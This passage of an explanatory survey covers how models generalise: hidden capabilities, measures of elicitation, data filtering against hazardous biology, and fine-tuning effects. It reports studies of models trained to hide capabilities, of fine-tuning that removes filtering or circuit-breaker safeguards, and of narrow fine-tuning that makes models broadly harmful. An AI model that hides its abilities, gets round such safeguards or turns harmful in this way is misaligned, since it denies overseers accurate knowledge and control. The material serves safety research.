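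A model that draws small blue circles through an unusual pathway still has the capability by Park and colleagues' definition. The pathway matters more for their claim that the second phase connects ordinary labels to this same capability. The transplant is better evidence for that claim because the codes come from the module that the model will later use with ordinary labels, but it worked in only some runs.

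A failed intervention also doesn't prove that a model lacks a capability. *The Elicitation Game* used language models trained to hide a capability, and changing their internal state sometimes failed to reveal it when other methods succeeded. Park and colleagues' models may therefore have had some ability to draw small blue circles before step 6,000 that none of their methods could elicit.

### Counting what a model has to learn

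When fine-tuning improves a model, it can likewise be unclear whether the model learned a new skill or learned to use one it already had. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call the first *teaching* and the second *eliciting*, and propose to tell them apart by how much information the model absorbs from the training data.

Their measure uses the model's loss on each answer, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. This is the number of bits needed to send the answer to someone who has the same model. The researchers add up the losses on n training examples, recording each one just before the model trains on it. They then subtract what n new examples would cost with the finished model:

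EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n·L_test(θ*)

EDL stands for excess description length. Here, θᵢ₋₁ are the weights before training on example i, θ* are the final weights, and L_test is the average loss on new examples.

EDL counts only what a model learns that helps it predict new examples. If the answers are 100 coin flips, encoding them during training takes one bit each, or 100 bits in total. Even if the finished model has memorised those flips, encoding 100 new ones with it still takes 100 bits, so EDL is 100 − 100 = 0.

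As a simple case of eliciting, suppose a model can already respond to a task in eight ways, which all give different answers to the first question. The model gives the correct answer a probability of 1/8, so its loss on that question is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it then uses the right way and makes no more errors, EDL is 3 bits, however many examples follow.

Donoway and colleagues compare this with a task made up of K separate concepts, each of which the model has to see at least once. If an example of an unfamiliar concept costs Δ bits more than one of a familiar concept, the expected value is approximately

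EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

The table applies this formula to 100 concepts that cost one extra bit each, and compares the result with the eight known responses.

| Training examples | Eliciting: total bits | Eliciting: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.015 | 59 | 0.30 |
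| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 100 | 0.10 |

If a model already has a capability, the number of bits it absorbs per example falls from the start. If it has to learn the capability, the number rises until the model has seen most of the concepts and then falls, and the model absorbs many more bits in total.

The measure has some weaknesses. It depends on the training algorithm, so a comparison between models is fair only if they train in the same way. A model that can already multiply may have to learn to write "The answer is" before each number, which adds bits unrelated to multiplication. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. A low total also doesn't prove that the skill was already present, because a very simple new rule takes few bits to learn.

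EDL applies to training, but counting bits in the same way also helps with the circle experiments. Choosing the best of 16 settings gives the model at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and choosing the best of five colour labels gives it about 2.3. Either amount is far too little to describe how to draw a small blue circle. The transplanted module has thousands of trained weights, so it could contribute far more information, although it was also trained without pictures of small blue circles.

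### Hidden skills in language models

*Bits That Count* (2026) applies EDL to several families of language models, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. Eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough for the model to reach much of its best performance.

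Donoway and colleagues also controlled what the model already knew. When they taught models multiplication beforehand, a related task that would otherwise have required teaching looked like eliciting, and the information required fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between tasks, because the task stays the same and only the model's earlier training changes.

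Another way to limit what fine-tuning can add is to train very few of the model's parameters. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from training all of them, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If each parameter is a 32-bit number, 100 of them hold at most 3,200 bits. That is too little to store much of a complicated skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. However, some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the answers, which needs very little information.

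These results make hidden capabilities plausible in much larger models than the ones that draw circles. But they show only that finished models have skills that ordinary prompts don't bring out, so they don't test the two-phase claim. To test that claim in a language model, researchers would have to apply the same interventions at many checkpoints and compare the results with those from ordinary prompts.

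### Does the timing depend on the seed?

Park and colleagues found that interventions began to work at about the same training step in every run. They suggest that a model gains the ability to change a concept in a transition that hardly depends on its starting weights. By contrast, Baherwani and colleagues found that language models of the same size learned to copy a list at very different times, and some small models never learned to do it.

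Part of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Baherwani and colleagues used ordinary prompts, and Park and colleagues' runs also varied a lot when tested that way. Models might therefore become able to copy at about the same point in every training run, even if the point at which copying appears in their answers varies. Inserting attention patterns from a later checkpoint can't test this, because it supplies the part the model hasn't yet learned.

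Some indirect evidence supports this possibility. Baherwani and colleagues noticed that a single model learned to copy different strings at different times. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, they listed the 16 attention heads that mattered most for each string. The lists for two strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% for heads chosen at random. They speculate that the model may learn how to copy separately from when to copy. If so, it could have the skill for some time before using it on a particular string, much like a diffusion model in the first phase.

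*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examines attention to the previous token, one of the patterns involved in copying. Across different seeds of the Pythia models, this pattern consistently began to form between about training steps 512 and 2,000, although its place in the network varied. At least one part of copying therefore develops at a consistent time, even though the full skill does not.

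The two kinds of task may also differ in how much they depend on chance. A slightly bluer circle has a slightly smaller error, so training can improve colour gradually. An attention pattern may barely help until it is nearly right, so learning one may depend more on luck. If so, the point in training when a model learns to change colour could be more predictable than the point when it learns to copy a list.

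Five runs are also too few to rule out that a run occasionally gains the capability late. If 20% of runs did, the chance that all five would gain it on time would still be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

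## Using these findings to predict and control generalisation

A developer who wants to control how a model generalises can choose its training data, filter some of it out, or train the finished model further. The evidence on choosing data comes mostly from small image generators. The tests of filtering and further training used language models, some with billions of parameters.

### Choosing data when there are many concepts

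The coverage experiments support adding new combinations rather than more examples of familiar ones when the budget is fixed. Sethi and colleagues suggest that, if large models behave like the small ones, people who train them may have to seek out the values and combinations that users ask for.

The amount of training data needed depends on how well the model recombines what it has seen. Ten concepts with five values each make 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Most of the concept pairs that Sethi and colleagues tested recombined well at 75% coverage, which for these ten concepts would be about 7.3 million combinations. At 208 images per combination, the lowest density in their experiment with colours and shapes, the training set would need 1.5 billion images.

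In the best case, with perfectly additive codes, 1 + 10 × 4 = 41 combinations would be enough, one as a base and one for each remaining value of each concept. However, each new value would appear only once, with the base values of the other nine concepts. A standard statistical design called an orthogonal array mixes the values better. With 50 combinations, it pairs every value with every value of the other concepts exactly twice.

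A diffusion model probably would not learn the general rule from 50 combinations, because it could memorise them instead. Even ten positions per shape were too few for Sethi and colleagues' models. But Redhardt and colleagues' networks needed only a small share of the possible tasks when there were many of them, so 7.3 million is probably far too high. There is no reliable way yet to calculate the right number from a list of concepts.

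The training data also has to cover the range of each concept, and some ranges matter more than others. When Sethi and colleagues requested an unfamiliar size from their model of size, position, shape and colour, accuracy on size fell to 54.6%, but the other three concepts stayed at 100%. When they requested an unfamiliar position, the model never got the position right, and accuracy also fell to 79.5% for size and 32.0% for shape, while colour was unaffected. These results come from a single run, but they suggest extending the range of positions if a developer can extend only one range.

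### Filtering out a dangerous subject

Developers also remove data to stop a model from learning something harmful. Okawa and colleagues point out that a filter will almost certainly miss a few examples in a large dataset, but these examples would not matter if the concept stayed below its critical frequency.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens to test whether filtering the training data could keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. For safety, they measured what the models had learned with questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

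Their filter used a list of key terms that another language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data. The stronger version of the filter removed the rest, which made up 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. In the final stage, a milder version passed documents with two or more terms to a classifier, which cleared about half of them. Running the filters took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

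The test was flawed, because always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version and a little better than chance on multiple choice. Filtering did not appear to harm their abilities in other subjects.

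Filtering's advantage was greatest when someone tried to restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on text about the removed subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models whose safeguards were added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal response to harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

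This fits the evidence on hidden capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) summarises earlier work that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A model trained on filtered data has far fewer such abilities to uncover. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, but they expect good training text to be harder to obtain than computing time. The dataset and questions they used cost their creators over $200,000.

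### Is there a safe number of examples?

*Deep Ignorance* doesn't test the idea of a critical frequency, because its filters removed as much as possible. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) varied how much the filter missed. They trained small language models on simple stories in English and Spanish, and tried to keep the models from learning Spanish. The models' predictions of Spanish text improved quickly when even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter.

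One per cent of the Spanish stories was about 7 million tokens, so this result doesn't rule out a much lower threshold. The measure also matters. Shilov and colleagues measured loss, which can improve gradually from the first example, while Okawa and colleagues counted correct pictures. A model could get better at predicting Spanish words long before it can write a Spanish sentence.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) offer more evidence against relying on a threshold. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. When they randomly changed more of its labels, filtering became much less effective, with the first additional errors reducing its effectiveness most. They also note that GPT-2,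 an older language model, learned some French from short quotations in English web pages.

Even if a threshold exists, staying below it could require an extremely accurate filter. Verma and colleagues put the threshold for a celebrity's face at 364 images. If the training data contained a million pictures of someone, a filter would have to catch more than 99.96% of them to stay below that. A filter that caught 98% would leave 20,000. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

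Larger datasets may make filtering harder. Shilov and colleagues cite research on deliberately planted training examples, in which the number needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If ordinary examples work the same way, the share of documents a filter can miss shrinks as the dataset grows. So even if the critical frequency in the circle experiments is real, it may not be much use to developers of large models.

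### Filtering words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford tried to reduce both kinds of error by filtering individual tokens. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention *E. coli* once, and a document-level filter must keep or discard the entire article. Their filter marks only the medical part. They then either keep the marked tokens in the input without training the model to predict them, or replace them with a placeholder.

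They measure the effect by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the filtered model's computation with placeholders, and about 1/30 with whole documents removed. The 1/7,000 figure probably depends on extending a curve beyond the models they trained, since the largest would have taken only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest if training text grew in proportion to model size. The exam results don't depend on extending a curve. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, with no noticeable loss in other subjects apart from a slight one in biology.

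The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few examples the filter misses.

Filtering also made it easier to train models later to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse these questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it still answered other questions. They suggest that this model only had to recognise text unlike anything it had learned to predict. But filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily teach them to refuse one and discuss the other.

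### Giving a concept its own part of the network

Shilov and colleagues propose a method that depends less on finding every example of the unwanted subject. They reserve a small part of the network for that subject. In the experiment with Spanish, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 other units in each layer. Labelled Spanish text can change only the reserved part, and labelled English text trains the rest with that part switched off. Unlabelled text can change the whole network. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

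The Spanish deliberately left in the unlabelled text still mostly changed the reserved part. That part was already the best at Spanish, so it probably received the most useful corrections. In one run, the remaining network learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, or about 0.7% as many.

This leakage shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. The method also uses factored representations unusually directly, because it imposes the separation during training instead of relying on the data to produce it. In a test on Wikipedia, it made training on general subjects about 5% less efficient. Shilov and colleagues describe their results as a proof of concept, since their largest model had only 254 million parameters.

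### Can a model rebuild what the filter removed?

Filtering every blue triangle out of the training data, but keeping blue circles and red triangles, probably won't stop a model from generating blue triangles, because it can combine the colour and shape it learned from the remaining examples. Removing everything blue is more likely to work, since models extrapolate poorly. Whether a filter can remove a concept therefore depends on whether the model can build that concept from others left in the data.

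In the Wikipedia test, Shilov and colleagues compared a model trained without biology articles, which were 3.7% of the text, with one trained without articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment as well. The second model was worse at predicting biology text, so the first must have learned some biology from the neighbouring articles. But it may have learned biological facts stated in the medical articles, rather than working out biology from chemistry.

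The first model needed 85 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the second needed 92 million. A model that had learned biology and then gone through a standard unlearning procedure needed only 13 million.

It is easier to give a filtered model the missing facts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. The models had evidently kept the general abilities needed to use that information, so a search tool could restore much of what the filter had removed. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the abstracts in this way, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and access to the abstract.

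Filtering has worked less well against toxic language and willingness to follow harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models trained on filtered data were sometimes easier to trick than those trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies. Rathi and Radford similarly point out that the words in toxic text also appear in other contexts in the training data. Filtering out the properties of a virus is therefore like withholding a colour, while filtering out insults is more like withholding blue triangles but keeping other blue shapes and other triangles. This interpretation is plausible, but none of these experiments compared a withheld value with a withheld combination in the same language model.

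### When narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning failed to repair Okawa and colleagues' image model because it overwrote what the model had already learned. In large language models, fine-tuning can also change far more than the developer intended. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained model on code with security flaws. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the model then also gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Later researchers got the same effect by fine-tuning on other narrow subjects, including risky financial advice.

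A model trained on insecure code can learn to be harmful in general, much as a model shown only red triangles can conclude that triangles are always red. Every flawed program in the training data fits both the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broad rule "be harmful", and nothing in the data indicates that the model should stay harmless elsewhere. We still need to explain why training so often selects the broad rule.

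One answer is that the model already has a suitable concept. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for directions in a pre-trained model's internal state that correspond to different kinds of character, and checked which became more active after narrow fine-tuning. On this account, fine-tuning makes the model act more like a toxic character it had learned from human writing. Strengthening an existing concept may take a smaller change than learning a new rule that applies to only one subject. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which general misalignment was easier to reach in training than narrow misalignment, and more stable.

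Zhang and colleagues caution that talk of personas may describe a correlation more than a mechanism, and their own experiments partly support this. They fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using the most upvoted answers in one dataset and the most downvoted in another. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones also caused some, which a toxic persona doesn't explain very well. Part of the effect may come from models forgetting their earlier safety training, which researchers had already observed after fine-tuning on harmless data.

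They also tried to keep the model from learning the broad rule by varying the learning rate during fine-tuning. When the training data was risky financial advice, no learning-rate schedule produced a model that learned the advice equally well but behaved noticeably better elsewhere. In most cases, the better a model fitted its narrow dataset, the worse its answers to other questions were.

### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

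Another option is to keep training from using the unwanted concept. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called concept ablation fine-tuning. They find a direction for the concept in the model's internal state and remove it while the model trains. If h is the internal state and u is a direction of length 1, the altered state is

h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). Training can no longer lower the loss by increasing the model's activation along u, so the model has to fit the data another way. Casademunt and colleagues report that models fine-tuned this way on insecure code were less misaligned, even though the training data was unchanged.

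Ablation selects between two rules that fit the training data equally well. It needs no new data, so it is useful when a developer can't obtain examples that separate the rules. However, someone has to know which concept is unwanted and find its direction, and that direction may overlap with a useful concept. If the unwanted direction u is (1, 0) and a useful concept lies along (0.6, 0.8), removing u leaves only (0, 0.8), and the useful concept loses 36% of its squared length. Ablation is therefore safest when the model's representation is already well factored.

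Comparing narrow and broad behaviour is a reasonable test of such a method, but it can't show that the model has learned the intended rule. A model that can't use one harmful direction might rely on another whose effects don't appear in its answers to the test questions.

### Can reinforcement learning teach new combinations?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that this can teach a language model to combine skills it already has. In their artificial tasks, a model that knows the functions f and g separately learns through reinforcement learning to apply one to the result of the other.

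Many researchers think instead that training after the first stage mainly makes existing abilities easier to use. Rathi and Radford take this view as part of their case for filtering. The two positions are hard to tell apart because reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model sometimes produces. Suppose a model combines two functions correctly once in 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 attempts, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one right (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If training raises its success rate to 90%, a sceptic can say that the model already had the skill, but the skill will seem new to a user who asks only once.

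A better test is whether the trained model can handle combinations it almost never solved before training, including chains longer than those it was trained on. Measuring how much information the model absorbs, as Donoway and colleagues do for fine-tuning, might also help. A reward that only marks an answer as right or wrong supplies at most one bit per attempt. Learning a skill in very few attempts would therefore suggest that the model already had it, but needing many attempts wouldn't prove that the skill was new, since most attempts may fail and teach the model little.

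### What researchers have been able to forecast

An explanation is more useful for controlling generalisation if it correctly predicts test results in advance. The table lists cases where researchers used a prior calculation or measurement to forecast what a model would learn or how it would generalise.

| Source | Known beforehand | Forecast | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rydel | Training facts and initial weights | When a network learns a rule | Linear networks |
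| Favero and colleagues | Levels and synonyms in a language | How the data required grows with each level | Artificial languages |
| *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* | Values missing from the data | Where the errors occur | Pictures of two shapes |
| Cagnetta and colleagues | Correlations between words | How fast the loss falls with more text | Small models of real text |
| *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* | Counts of short word sequences | When a model learns a fact | Language models trained on real text |
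| Zhang and colleagues | Internal state before fine-tuning | Which questions get worse answers afterwards | Language models with 32 billion parameters |

The forecasts are most exact when researchers control all the data. For real text, they either predict the overall loss or have large errors on individual facts.

Zhang and colleagues come closest to forecasting how fine-tuning changes a large model's behaviour. They recorded the original model's internal state as it processed each test question, then fitted a formula to predict the fine-tuned model's score on that question from this state. On questions not used for the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. But fitting the formula requires scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer couldn't use it to decide whether a new dataset is safe before training on it.

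A simpler predictor, the original pre-trained model's average score on each question, did much worse. Its correlation with the fine-tuned models' average scores was only about 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training data must also affect which answers get worse, because otherwise every narrow dataset would damage the same questions.

Several of the best-known explanations have not produced forecasts in this sense. Park and colleagues' rolling-ball formula requires the time of the turn as an input, and Okawa and colleagues' coin-toss model requires a probability of learning that nobody can read from the data. The toxic persona explains broad misalignment that researchers have already found. Concept signal is a partial exception because it gives the right order of learning for circles whose colours and sizes an experimenter has chosen, but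 nobody can calculate it for photographs.

Confident predictions about the effects of training data can also be wrong. O'Brien and colleagues expected that adding false documents about dangerous biology would protect their models better than filtering alone, but training on these documents often raised the models' scores on questions about the subject. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess answers.

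A fair test of whether recombination in image generators can be predicted would use a model whose training images are public. Researchers could count how many different colours each object is paired with in the captions, and how many objects each colour is paired with, then publish a list of the combinations they expect to fail before generating any pictures. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues found a link between object frequency and success in CLIP, which suggests that such a list would predict failures better than chance. However, CLIP only has to recognise a combination, so the link may not hold for models that have to draw one.
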